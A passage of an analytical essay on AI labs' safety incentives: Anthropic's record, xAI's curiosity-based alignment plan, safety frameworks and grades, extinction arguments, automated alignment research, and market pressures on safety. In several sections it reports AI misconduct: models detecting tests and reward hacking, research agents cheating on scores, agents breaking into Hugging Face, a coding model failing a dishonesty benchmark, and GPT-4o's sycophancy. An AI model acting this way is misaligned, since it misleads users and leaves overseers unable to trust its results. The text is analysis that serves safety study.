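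Some people would not count acceleration as a harm. One participant in the forum debate about Anthropic argues that faster medical progress could save people who are ill now, including members of his own family. Another replies that a few years' delay is trivial compared with the millions of good years that a catastrophe could destroy. The tally covers only the risk of harm, so it can't be used to settle their disagreement. Someone who gives most weight to people alive today could accept every number in it and still favour a company that is harmful by that measure.

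### Objections and replies

Any founder can claim that the other labs are worse, but they can't all be right. If a company knows nothing about how it compares with its rivals, it is as likely to displace a safer lab as a more dangerous one. The expected benefit of leading is then zero, and the tally's total becomes +0.5. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on Glover's paper, raises the related worry that people who believed such arguments would use them to rationalise all sorts of terrible behaviour.

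The argument can still be sound in some cases. A lab doesn't have to be the best, only better than the one it displaces. Asking what would happen if everyone did the same doesn't help much. Glover cites the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that we have to describe the act fully before we ask. The question then becomes what would happen if everyone took such a job when an equally qualified person would otherwise take it, and the answer is the same as for one person. But outsiders still have reason to be wary. Among people who consider starting a lab, those who overrate their own carefulness are the most likely to go ahead. The founders of existing labs will therefore tend to overrate their carefulness, even if prospective founders in general do not.

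The staff's reply about the extra racer is also only partly convincing. A company whose researchers are already working as fast as they can may still be able to choose how long to test a model and when to release it, and a new rival can take that choice away. Anthropic cited pressure from competitors when it pulled back from its pledge to halt or withhold models. If competition can do that to a company founded to be careful, it can presumably do it to OpenAI. Researchers use formal race models to study when one more competitor makes all the others less careful.

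The estimate also depends on where the people and money would otherwise have gone. If a new lab raises $10 billion, but $7 billion of it would have gone to existing labs anyway, only $3 billion is new to the field, so the lab speeds up AI much less than its budget suggests. The same reasoning reduces its credit for safety work. If its researchers would have developed the same methods at a university or another lab, the company loses the half point for safety methods in the tally. If they would have done something better, such as designing effective regulation, the loss of that work counts against the company.

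Anthropic's defenders answer that much of this research could not have been done elsewhere. In the comments on *My understanding of Anthropic strategy*, its author explains that the company did not expect to get enough money from donors to work on the best models, so it needed investors and products. She adds that being one of the leading companies brings influence over policy. Another commenter has not seen a convincing reason why the research needs such large models, and asks why Anthropic talks of competing with DeepMind and OpenAI instead of just working with large models. The distinction is fair, because studying powerful models is different from selling the most powerful ones, but sales are one way to pay for the computing that the research needs.

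If Anthropic had not existed, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would still have been at the frontier, so Anthropic can't be blamed for the whole danger of advanced AI. Defenders also complain that critics overlook this and compare the company with a world in which nobody would have been at the frontier without it. But this reply doesn't answer critics who compare Anthropic with what its founders could have done instead, such as doing research on weaker models, campaigning for regulation or staying a step behind the leaders.

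### The dispute over whether Anthropic sped up AI

The best-documented evidence of acceleration comes from before Anthropic existed. According to the journalist Karen Hao's book on OpenAI, Dario Amodei argued there that the company should scale up its language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately. For GPT-3, unveiled in 2020, he wanted to use all 10,000 chips of a new supercomputer at once. Until then, a model trained on a few dozen chips had been considered large, and some of his colleagues preferred to scale up more gradually. In January 2020, four of Anthropic's seven future founders also helped write a paper, available to competitors, on scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves with more data, computing power and adjustable numbers.

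The founders' record at OpenAI is relevant to how well their motives predicted their conduct. The post on Anthropic's strategy says the company's founders had led safety and policy work at OpenAI, which one commenter calls misleading. Another commenter points out that it is literally true of Amodei. He led the safety team from 2016 to 2018, then directed research for about two years, including the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. His later job matters more to people who think scaling was the dangerous part.

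Hao's account of how rivals reacted is evidence against the idea that the same thing would soon have happened anyway. DeepMind put more resources into language models because of GPT-3. But Google's leaders did not adopt a proposal to pool computing power for one giant model, Meta's were not interested, and Chinese companies treated the approach as one new direction among several. They committed only after ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022 showed that people wanted such a product. Hao concludes that nobody else, even in Silicon Valley, was ready to spend on that scale.

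If she is right, Altman needed to ask in 2015 how much sooner AI would come if he joined in, as well as whether anyone could stop it. One forum critic guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. At the tally's rate of 2 points a year, three years would add 6 points of risk, and the benefits would have to be three times as large as in the example to offset this. That estimate is probably too harsh, because releasing a chatbot earlier doesn't bring dangerous systems forward by the same amount. Later progress also depends on how quickly companies can build chips, data centres and power stations. The early products also gave governments and researchers some warning.

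More importantly, OpenAI was mostly responsible for this acceleration. GPT-3 and the scaling paper came out before Anthropic was founded, and OpenAI released ChatGPT. Amodei's earlier work can count against him in a judgment of his character, but a judgment of the company has to leave it out, since all of it would still have happened if he and his colleagues had left OpenAI to work outside AI. Their departure may even have slowed OpenAI down for a while.

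The forum debate has much less evidence to draw on for the years since 2021. One critic says a good version of Anthropic would make real progress on alignment, get people to take the danger seriously, support regulation and avoid intensifying the race. In his view, the actual company has made a little progress on alignment and done the opposite of the other three. He accepts that safety research might require a lab to race, but puts the chance below one half. He says the lab's leaders ought to be extremely sure that racing is necessary, given how much they personally gain from believing it. He also suspects that a model 25% worse than the best would be almost as profitable, in which case the company could afford to lag.

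A defender of Anthropic replies that several things might not exist if OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the only companies at the frontier, among them the present level of cooperation with the British government's AI testers, much of the research on models that scientists deliberately train to misbehave, and the very large sums now expected to go to safety work. He thinks Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI on most measures of responsible conduct, even though it did not keep to its original safety framework. But he says he is uncertain whether the company has been good on balance.

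Neither man estimates by how many months Anthropic has sped up or slowed down AI development, though the answer depends heavily on that number. It can't be inferred from the company's size. Anthropic's stock-market listing raised more than $90 billion, but some of that money would otherwise have gone to OpenAI, which was still struggling to close a much smaller funding round at the time. Rival labs' internal messages would be better evidence. The critics' case would be much stronger if those messages showed that the labs had cut testing short or moved a release forward because of a new Claude model, as OpenAI's early emails show that it raised salaries because of DeepMind. With the tally's other figures unchanged, Anthropic would lower the risk by 1.5 points if it had sped up development by three months, and raise it by one point if it had sped up development by eighteen months. The evidence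 in the forum debate doesn't rule out either amount of acceleration.

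## Judging a company that has no adequate alignment plan

When we tallied the risks, we gave a company credit for leading in place of a worse one. We assumed that the company could control what it builds. No frontier lab has shown that it could control a system far more capable than its own engineers, so we need to know how much good intentions and careful habits help without a working plan.

### What an adequate plan would contain

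A plan for aligning very capable systems needs at least a target, a method, a test that the method could fail, and a condition for stopping. Drug companies work roughly this way. They choose a disease, develop a compound they have some reason to think will treat it, and run a trial. If the trial shows the compound doesn't work, the regulator refuses to approve it.

The target describes how the system should behave, precisely enough that two readers would usually agree on whether the system had behaved that way. "Shut down when an authorised person says so" is precise enough, though far from complete, while "benefit humanity" is too vague. The method is a training procedure and a reason to believe that it gives the system the intended target, not a different one that produces the same behaviour during training.

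A test can fail only if the lab decides beforehand which results would mean that its method hasn't worked. The system must also be unable to pass just by recognising the test, which is becoming harder to ensure. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Finally, a condition for stopping specifies which results halt training or release, who can give the order to stop, and what has to change before work resumes.

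Safety frameworks mostly cover the tests and the condition for stopping. To find a lab's target and method, we also have to look at its research, its published guidance on how its models should behave, and its leaders' statements.

### xAI's plan

When Musk described xAI's plan in July 2023, he said he would pause work on superintelligence if he could, but a pause didn't seem realistic. Instead he wanted to build an AI that was "maximally curious, maximally truth-seeking". He thought it would spare humanity because a world with people is more interesting than one without them, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming morality into the system, because someone would have to choose whose morality to use. He also feared that an AI given a definition of good could easily flip to the opposite of good.

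The blogger Scott Alexander replied the same month in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He first argued against making curiosity the AI's goal, noting that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies rarely benefits the flies. A curious AI might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness, or make half of humanity miserable as a control group. Even if it began by studying contented people, it would eventually learn enough and turn to something else. It might also find it more efficient to scan everyone and run simulations.

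Alexander also objects that nobody knows how to build a maximally curious AI. Engineers can reward behaviour that looks curious, but many different goals would produce that behaviour. An AI that explores Mayan ruins and sends probes to Neptune's moons may want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest if the solar system were empty. Or it may value complexity, in which case it might prefer random noise to people. Alexander says this problem is no worse for xAI than for any other lab.

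He would rather have labs work on AI that follows orders. Customers can use such a system now, so engineers get practice before the stakes are high, and people could tell later versions to help with alignment research. The owner can also tell it to stop. If Musk made an AI curious instead, he would still be choosing its goal, but he couldn't change it later.

This reply is convincing about xAI's plan, but an obedient system is still dangerous if its owner has bad intentions. Alexander expects that many people would have obedient AIs and that governments could still defend themselves, much as they do today. His expectation depends on no single lab getting far ahead.

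xAI's first written policy, xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), applied only to future models that weren't yet in development. The company promised an update within three months and took six. In the August version, xAI (2025) addressed malicious use and loss of control. One of its measures was MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure will state something it has otherwise shown it knows to be false. xAI counted a dishonesty rate below one in two as acceptable for release, a standard that AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* calls crazy.

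A week later, xAI announced a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, and released it even though its dishonesty rate of 71.9% failed the company's own test. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the company didn't directly acknowledge breaking its own rule. It argued that the model was less capable of dangerous work than Grok 4 and that few people would use it as a general assistant. The second reason might be adequate for the risk of false answers to users, but a coding agent also takes actions on computers, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

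xAI has since rewritten the framework at least twice. In December 2025, xAI (2025) produced a version to comply with California's new law on frontier AI. The latest, of 30 June 2026, follows a European Union code of practice, and in it xAI (2026) covers cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Since outside rules shaped both versions, they reveal little about what the company would do by choice. A longer list of risks also doesn't explain how to give a system the goal that Musk described.

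### The other labs' plans

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is the most convenient comparison of what the labs have published. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. The table compares the main documents with the four requirements, and much of its detail comes from the index's findings.

| Lab and framework | Target | Method | Test that could fail | Condition for stopping |
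|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2 (April 2026) | Published description of intended behaviour | Training, plus research on detecting misaligned behaviour | Capability and misalignment tests, with mostly qualitative thresholds | Company will consider a pause, partly depending on competitors |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Published description of intended behaviour | Training, plus monitoring of models' reasoning | Tests in three risk categories | Stronger safeguards at a "High" threshold, but leaders can override the safety group |
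| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | Outcomes to avoid, including misalignment and manipulation | Training, plus monitoring | Tests for critical capability levels | No clear body that can halt a release against the executives' wishes |
| xAI, Frontier AI Framework (June 2026) | Curiosity and truth-seeking, in Musk's account | No credible strategy, in the reviewers' judgment | Dishonesty below 50% in the August 2025 version | Nothing in the August 2025 version tied a failed test to a release decision |

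The labs do best at specifying targets for how their models should behave. Anthropic and OpenAI describe theirs in detail, and Meta has promised to publish a specification that covers honesty and whether a model accepts being shut down. But a model that meets its target may still do harm if the target is wrong. One of the index's reviewers points out that in some of the worst cases so far, including suicides and cyberattacks, alignment was arguably working "too well", because the model flattered a vulnerable user or obeyed a malicious one.

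The companies do worst on methods. The reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These labs put much of their effort into interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, and into reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. A reviewer rightly objects that "detection is not prevention", but detection is still valuable to a lab that would actually withhold a model if it found a dangerous goal in time.

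All the labs run tests, but outsiders often can't tell which result would change a decision. Anthropic goes furthest in disclosure. It has committed to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and it must bring in an outside reviewer if a report on its most capable models omits important information. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers had finished only after a period of broad internal use. The company has no written duty to notify anyone outside if a model exceeds its limit for unacceptable risk. OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* adds risk tiers for loss of control and harmful manipulation.

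Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all softened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. According to Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei defends Anthropic's changes as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is useful when a rule turns out to be badly written, but it also lets a company abandon a good rule when following it would hurt its business.

### The Safety Index grades

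The index also grades the companies on existential safety, meaning how well they have prepared for extreme risks from systems that match or exceed human abilities. The latest edition is from summer 2026. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave the grades for December 2025.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D | D+ |
| OpenAI | D | D+ |
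| Google DeepMind | D | D |
| Meta | F | F |
| xAI | F | F |

For the July grades, the institute collected public documents and survey answers up to 3 June 2026 and gave them to seven outside experts, who used 37 indicators in six areas. Four indicators concern existential safety: the company's strategy, its monitoring and control of models it uses internally, its technical safety research, and its support for outside researchers. Each expert graded only the areas they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the grades.

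The grade therefore measures more than the plan. The three leading labs scored above the rest because of their research and their support for outsiders, even though the reviewers thought none of them had an explicit strategy. A lab could improve its grade by funding more university research without changing its plan.

The institute can't verify what companies report, and it has trouble distinguishing a lab with a poor strategy from one that keeps a good strategy secret. This matters most for xAI, which didn't answer the survey. The reviewers also used xAI's August 2025 framework, although a newer one already existed. The newer one might have helped xAI a little, but the reviewers' main complaint was that they saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

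The panel shares some of the institute's concerns. Its members include Stuart Russell and David Krueger, who have both warned publicly about extreme risks. A different panel might have graded less severely. A rise from D to D+ could easily come from a change in the panel, which gained a member between the two editions. The gap between the three leaders and the two companies with an F is more reliable, because it appears in both editions.

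### Why motives might make no difference

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have worked on AI risk for many years, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a difference between a D and an F won't save anyone. Their argument has four main steps:

1. Engineers don't design a modern AI's goals. They train a network until it behaves well, without knowing what it has come to pursue.
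2. Its real goals will probably differ from the intended ones, and the difference will matter once the system has options that it never had in training.
3. A system far more capable than people would get its way, and very few goals are best served by leaving people alive and free.
4. Engineers can't learn from the first serious failure, because nobody will survive it.

It follows that a superintelligence made with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whatever its builder's motives. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to the book, applies this argument to xAI. It argues that xAI's methods probably wouldn't produce a system that cares about truth, and that such a system would still be lethal because happy and free people are not an efficient means of producing truths. It adds that many alignment plans are too vague to criticise in detail.

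A lab's motives matter less when taking care is less likely to prevent harm. In the earlier decision that carried 91 points of harm, the sincere lab had an 80% chance of taking care and the commercial lab had a 30% chance. Their motives mattered so much because we assumed that care always works. If it works only one time in ten, the labs' expected harms are 83.7 and 88.3 points, a difference of less than 5. If it never works, both labs cause 91 points of harm regardless of their motives.

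This result depends on both labs building the system. A careful lab can also refuse to build it, which works even when nobody has an alignment method. So a lab without a method can still differ from its rivals if it has set a condition for stopping and would obey it. Refusing helps less if a rival then builds the same system, which is one reason Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban that covers everyone.

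The argument depends on its second and fourth steps. A careful lab has some basis for making AI safer if training usually gives systems roughly the goals that engineers intend, or if dangerous systems fail in small ways before they fail in large ones. Mowshowitz takes a similar view of Anthropic. He thinks the company looks very good if the problems are hard but its approach could solve them, and that the outlook is grim for everyone if the problems are much harder than that.

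### Learning without a full plan

Many researchers expect plans to improve as labs work on real systems. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* argues that current models mostly do what their developers intend. Developers have applied more and more training pressure, which should have produced alien goals according to the classic account, yet the author finds the resulting models nice and a little naive. The author is not fully convinced, however. Good behaviour is also weaker evidence of alignment than it used to be, because models can now often recognise when they are being tested.

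Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* disputes one of the book's central arguments without assuming that alignment will happen by itself. He describes developers controlling both a system's motivations and its options well enough to use its labour safely. In his view, the system doesn't have to be a perfect guardian of humanity if it can do useful work without getting a good opportunity to cause a disaster.

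Some evidence suggests that labs without an adequate alignment plan can still handle particular failures very differently. The safety company Gray Swan has published tests of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for two Claude models, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The tests used only 25 scenarios, and Google's newer models did best on a different test, so these figures don't rank the labs overall. But they make it hard to claim that all labs without an adequate plan are equally careless.

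### What the automated researchers achieved

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested the optimistic view more directly. Working in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, the researchers examined whether AI agents could find training methods that correct ten known faults in other models, including deception, flattery, power seeking and reward hacking.

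For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a method, train a small model for about half an hour and receive a score. The score was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that the method had closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score)

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The researchers combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any one of them doesn't improve, so an agent couldn't do well by fixing only the easiest. They also kept one benchmark secret and ran separate conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

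Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, for all ten faults, the agents' top method also improved the model on the secret benchmark, and that the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for human researchers. This comparison favors the agents because the 28 humans had up to eight hours to propose an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while each of the agents' winning methods was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

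The study is good evidence that a lab can produce usable safety research without a full plan. The agents improved small models from Google, Meta, Microsoft and others, so a rival could use the methods on its own systems. An agent also cost much less than a human researcher, at about $4 an hour compared with $150.

However, the fixes made the models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them. These drops passed the researchers' check because it could reliably catch only larger ones, and Anthropic wrote in its summary that the fixes didn't degrade the models' abilities. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by training the same model again to get a better score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

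In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This experiment is closer to what a lab would need, because a weaker model helped align a stronger one. But the stronger model was only slightly more capable and had already received some alignment training.

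Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) separated two questions: how alignment research can keep up with more capable models, and what to do once models are smarter than people. The August study helps with the first but leaves the second mostly open, because the agents worked on faults that existing tests could measure. If a fault were so new or rare that no test for it existed, the agents would have nothing to optimise. Faults that appear only during days of work might not stop the agents but would probably slow them down, because observing such a fault reliably can take many long runs. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements survive long further training on other tasks.

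The study also doesn't refute Yudkowsky and Soares. The agents succeeded by failing many times on models too weak to do damage, and the book's fourth step is that nobody can do this with a superintelligence. But the study does make it more likely that careful labs will have precautions that work on the systems that come before superintelligence. That would make motives more important, because a precaution protects people only if the lab uses it. If precautions worked half the time instead of one time in ten, the difference between the sincere and commercial labs would rise from less than 5 points to almost 23.

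## Finding where profit pays for safety

Many precautions earn or save a lab more than they cost, so a lab that wants only money will use them. To identify these precautions, we have to ask who would suffer from a failure and whether those people can make the company pay for it.

### Six pressures on a selfish lab

Customers put the most dependable pressure on labs because they suffer directly when a product fails. A business that lets an AI agent work on its accounts doesn't want the agent to invent figures, delete files or leak clients' data. Labs therefore compete on reliability, and much of that work is alignment in the narrow sense. But customers reward only what they can see. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving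 unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores hardly changed, so a buyer comparing scores wouldn't have noticed. Customers also don't object to harm that they want to cause, and a reliable model may be just what a fraudster wants.

Concern for its reputation also gives a company a reason to avoid harming people who never bought its product, as long as the public can see the harm and knows which company caused it. Bengio and colleagues note that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread thinly, arrive late or are hard to trace. For example, a model that makes millions of people's decisions slightly worse might never damage its developer's reputation. Labs also share a reputation to some extent, so if one lab's accident makes people distrust all AI, its rivals bear part of the damage.

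Liability could cover almost any victim, since a court can make a company compensate a stranger. But it is unclear how well existing law fits AI. Victims may have to show which design choice hurt them while the company keeps its records private. Responsibility may also be divided among the lab, the firm that built an application on its model, the business that deployed it and the user. A court also can't collect more than a company owns, so liability gives little protection against the largest catastrophes.

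Insurance can turn a possible future lawsuit into a yearly premium. If an insurer charges careless labs more, a lab saves money by taking care even if it never has an accident. However, the insurer has to be able to measure how careful a lab is, and nobody has a long record of claims for AI systems that escape control. If the insurer charges every lab the same premium, an insured lab has less reason to be careful than an uninsured one.

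The need to recruit gives an AI company a reason to address some harms that its customers ignore. An engineer may worry about human extinction when choosing an employer, while a bank choosing a coding tool probably doesn't. Able researchers are scarce, and seven people left OpenAI for a new competitor largely because they distrusted OpenAI's leaders. This pressure weakens once employees own valuable shares, because a delayed release then costs them money too. It also weakens as the most worried people leave. A lab may be able to reassure applicants with a well-staffed safety team even if that team has no power over releases.

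Fear of regulation gives a lab a reason to prevent harms that lawmakers have noticed and inspectors can check. xAI, for instance, expanded its framework to comply with Californian law and a European code. A lab may also take voluntary precautions to make a stricter law seem unnecessary, but it then has a reason to drop them once the threat has passed. Companies can also gain from regulation, so they don't always support it out of fear. A lab also has to weigh all six pressures against the sales it would lose if a rival released first.

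### Alignment research that made chatbots saleable

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known example of safety research that turned out to be profitable. People compare or rate a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their judgements. Developers then train the first model to give answers that the second one rates highly. This lets them train for qualities they can recognise but can't write down as a formula, such as helpfulness and politeness.

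Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 because he thought it would help with alignment. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended that work, arguing that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until they have put basic solutions into practice. They need to see how training on human judgement goes wrong, for example when a model learns to mislead the people judging it. Several plans for supervising more capable systems, such as having two AIs debate in front of a human judge, depend on the same techniques. He added that avoiding RLHF might have slowed AI down at first but led to faster and more abrupt progress later, once companies discovered what their models could do.

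The main objection comes from the success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with RLHF. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic argues that RLHF was almost the only real difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3. He estimates that ChatGPT sped up AI as much as $10 billion of new investment would have. Christiano thinks the free chat interface and improvements to the underlying model mattered more, and that training on examples of good conversations would have had much the same effect as RLHF.

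The critic's best evidence is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved so badly in early 2023 that he considers it commercially useless. He thinks Microsoft trained it without RLHF. But he was guessing from outside the company, and Microsoft may simply have used poor data.

The two men also disagree about how much ChatGPT sped up the arrival of powerful AI. Christiano guesses one to four weeks, and the critic guesses about eight to sixteen. In the earlier tally, each year of acceleration added 2 points of risk, and safety methods that other labs adopted removed half a point. By that measure, Christiano's range adds at most 0.15 points, so the work would still be clearly beneficial. The critic's range adds 0.3 to 0.6 points, which could cancel the benefit if RLHF deserves all the credit for ChatGPT. Neither range fully accounts for the critic's further worry that ChatGPT drew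 more companies into the race.

Another commenter argues that Christiano's work on RLHF either made no difference, because others would have developed it anyway, or did harm by making AI more capable. Christiano replies that timing matters even when something is bound to happen, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This answers the objection, but developing the safety method earlier also meant an earlier commercial product. His defence therefore depends on the early start having helped alignment researchers more than it helped the companies building more capable models.

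### Meta's open weights

A model's weights are the numbers that its developers set by training it. In 2023, Meta began releasing the weights of its Llama models so that other people could run the models on their own computers. Zuckerberg later gave commercial reasons for this. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it loses few sales by giving models away. If outside developers build on Meta's models and improve them, Meta also depends less on a rival's technology.

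Researchers benefited whatever Meta's motives were. With the weights, they can look inside a model, deliberately train it to misbehave and test whether a correction works. The automated researchers used Meta's small models this way, along with other companies' models. Bengio and colleagues think recent open models may help more researchers study highly capable systems. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few outsiders could make their own.

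But Meta lost control over misuse when it released the weights. A user can train a downloaded model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Meta can't monitor what that user does, close the account or take the model back. If investigators can't trace a crime to a particular model, Meta also has little to fear from lawsuits or bad publicity. It therefore gains from what honest developers do with its models but suffers very little from what criminals do with them.

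Whether a release does more good than harm depends on what the model can do. Researchers can learn a lot about training failures from a fairly weak model, which gives criminals little they couldn't find elsewhere. A model that can break into well-defended networks is much more dangerous to release, and researchers could study it under supervision instead. But the commercial case for releasing it may be just as strong. A release policy that made AI safer in 2023 could therefore make it more dangerous a few years later, even if Meta's motives stayed the same.

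### The harm a company does not pay for

Economists call a cost or benefit an externality when it falls on people other than those who cause it. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a company spends *s* billion dollars on safety and the probability of an accident is

0.10 · e^(−s)

With no spending, the risk is 10%, and each extra billion removes about 63% of whatever risk remains. If an accident would cost the company *L* billion dollars, its total expected cost is

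s + 0.10 · L · e^(−s)

The company should keep spending until another dollar reduces expected losses by only one dollar. That happens when *s* equals the natural logarithm of 0.10·*L*, and the remaining risk is then 1/*L*.

A company that would lose $20 billion in an accident spends about $0.7 billion on safety and leaves a 5% risk. If the accident would cost everyone, including the company, $200 billion in total, society would want the company to spend about $3 billion, which would cut the risk to 0.5%.

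| Safety spending ($ billion) | Accident risk | Company's expected cost ($ billion) | Society's expected cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.7 | 5% | 1.7 | 10.7 |
| 3.0 | 0.5% | 3.1 | 4.0 |

Self-interest lowers society's cost from $20 billion to $10.7 billion, which achieves 58% of the saving that the best level of spending would bring. But a company that cares only about profit won't raise its safety spending from $0.7 billion to $3 billion, because that would leave it $1.4 billion worse off, even though society as a whole would gain $6.7 billion.

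How much the company would spend on safety depends a good deal on its share of the loss. If courts made it pay $100 billion, it would spend $2.3 billion and leave a 1% risk. It would spend nothing if it expected to lose less than $10 billion.

A company also can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose an accident would do $20 trillion of damage. Society would want the company to spend $7.6 billion on safety and run a risk of 0.005%. A company worth $20 billion would still spend $0.7 billion. One worth $1.3 trillion, about what Anthropic was worth after its first day of trading, would spend $4.9 billion if the accident would destroy it. The more valuable company has more reason to be careful, but it would still accept about fifteen times as much risk as society wants.

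### Safety in a chain of companies

The example has only one company, but a lab often sells its model to other firms that use it to serve the public. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) examines how this arrangement affects spending on safety. In its model, one lab supplies several competing firms, which could be travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelled bookings. When such accidents happen, the agencies are fined or lose reputation, but the lab loses nothing directly.

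Everyone tries to make as much profit as possible. The lab first decides how much safety training to do, and then bargains with each agency over a fee. The agencies do further safety training of their own and finally decide how much to sell. An agency's cost for each sale is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and *b* measures how expensive imperfect training is. *k* is the agency's own safety data, *n* is the lab's, and β measures how quickly more data reduces accidents. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the lab's general data is less useful to a travel agency than the agency's own.

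Tsoy finds that competing agencies invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it can expand and take customers from the others. It counts all of those customers as a gain, but the industry gains nothing when a customer only moves from one agency to another. For *m* firms, a fall in one firm's costs is worth more to that firm than to the whole industry by a factor of

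(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

where γ runs from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. With five firms and γ at 0.5, the factor is about 2.3. If β is 1 and the firms do some safety training themselves, they reach a safety level about 1.5 times as high as the most profitable one for the industry.

In the same example, the firms' safety level is still about 3% below the one that maximises the sum of profits and consumers' benefit from the products. Even this measure leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers. More competition doesn't always help, because as the number of firms grows, each sells less and has less to gain from lower costs, so it does less safety training itself.

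The lab profits from safety only through higher fees, and it has to share the gain with the agencies. Suppose the lab gets half the gain, ρ is 0.5, and the agencies pay a subscription and still do some training of their own. The lab then does only a quarter of the safety training that would be best for the industry. The agencies would all be better off if they jointly paid it to do more, but each one bargains separately. If the lab does all the safety training, however, competition can make a safer model so valuable to each agency that the lab invests more than would be best for the industry.

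In the model, if a government moves existing liability from the agencies to the lab, the lab raises its fees and safety doesn't change. Additional liability usually increases safety when training can prevent most of the accidents, but it also lowers profits. A minimum standard also increases safety, unless it is so strict that the lab leaves the market. If the agencies use a free open-weight model instead of the lab's, safety is generally lower because they lose the lab's extra training.

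Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become rarer in a predictable way as developers add data. The results also depend on the firms being alike and on AI not letting one drive out the rest. They give good reason to expect companies seeking profit to make their chatbots accurate and polite, but they don't show whether those companies would also work to prevent a loss of control over AI.

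### GPT-4o's flattery

In April 2025, customers' preferences made ChatGPT worse. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It also endorsed harmful and delusional statements, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

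OpenAI had started to reward the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, but its other tests went well and the users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' response, and later called this "the wrong call".

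The company corrected the mistake quickly. It saw that something was wrong by Sunday 27 April and changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. Altman admitted the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying", as Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*. Some business customers were worried, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* pointed them to a new public test that compares how much different models flatter. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let bad behaviour block a release even when users liked the model.

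OpenAI reversed the change without a regulator's order, but going back cost little because it already had the older version, and the flattery was obvious enough to embarrass the company. Milder flattery may be profitable. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 50% more than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people rated the flattering answers more highly, trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. A lab that follows its customers' ratings will therefore tend to keep flattery that they enjoy but don't notice.

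### Grok's images

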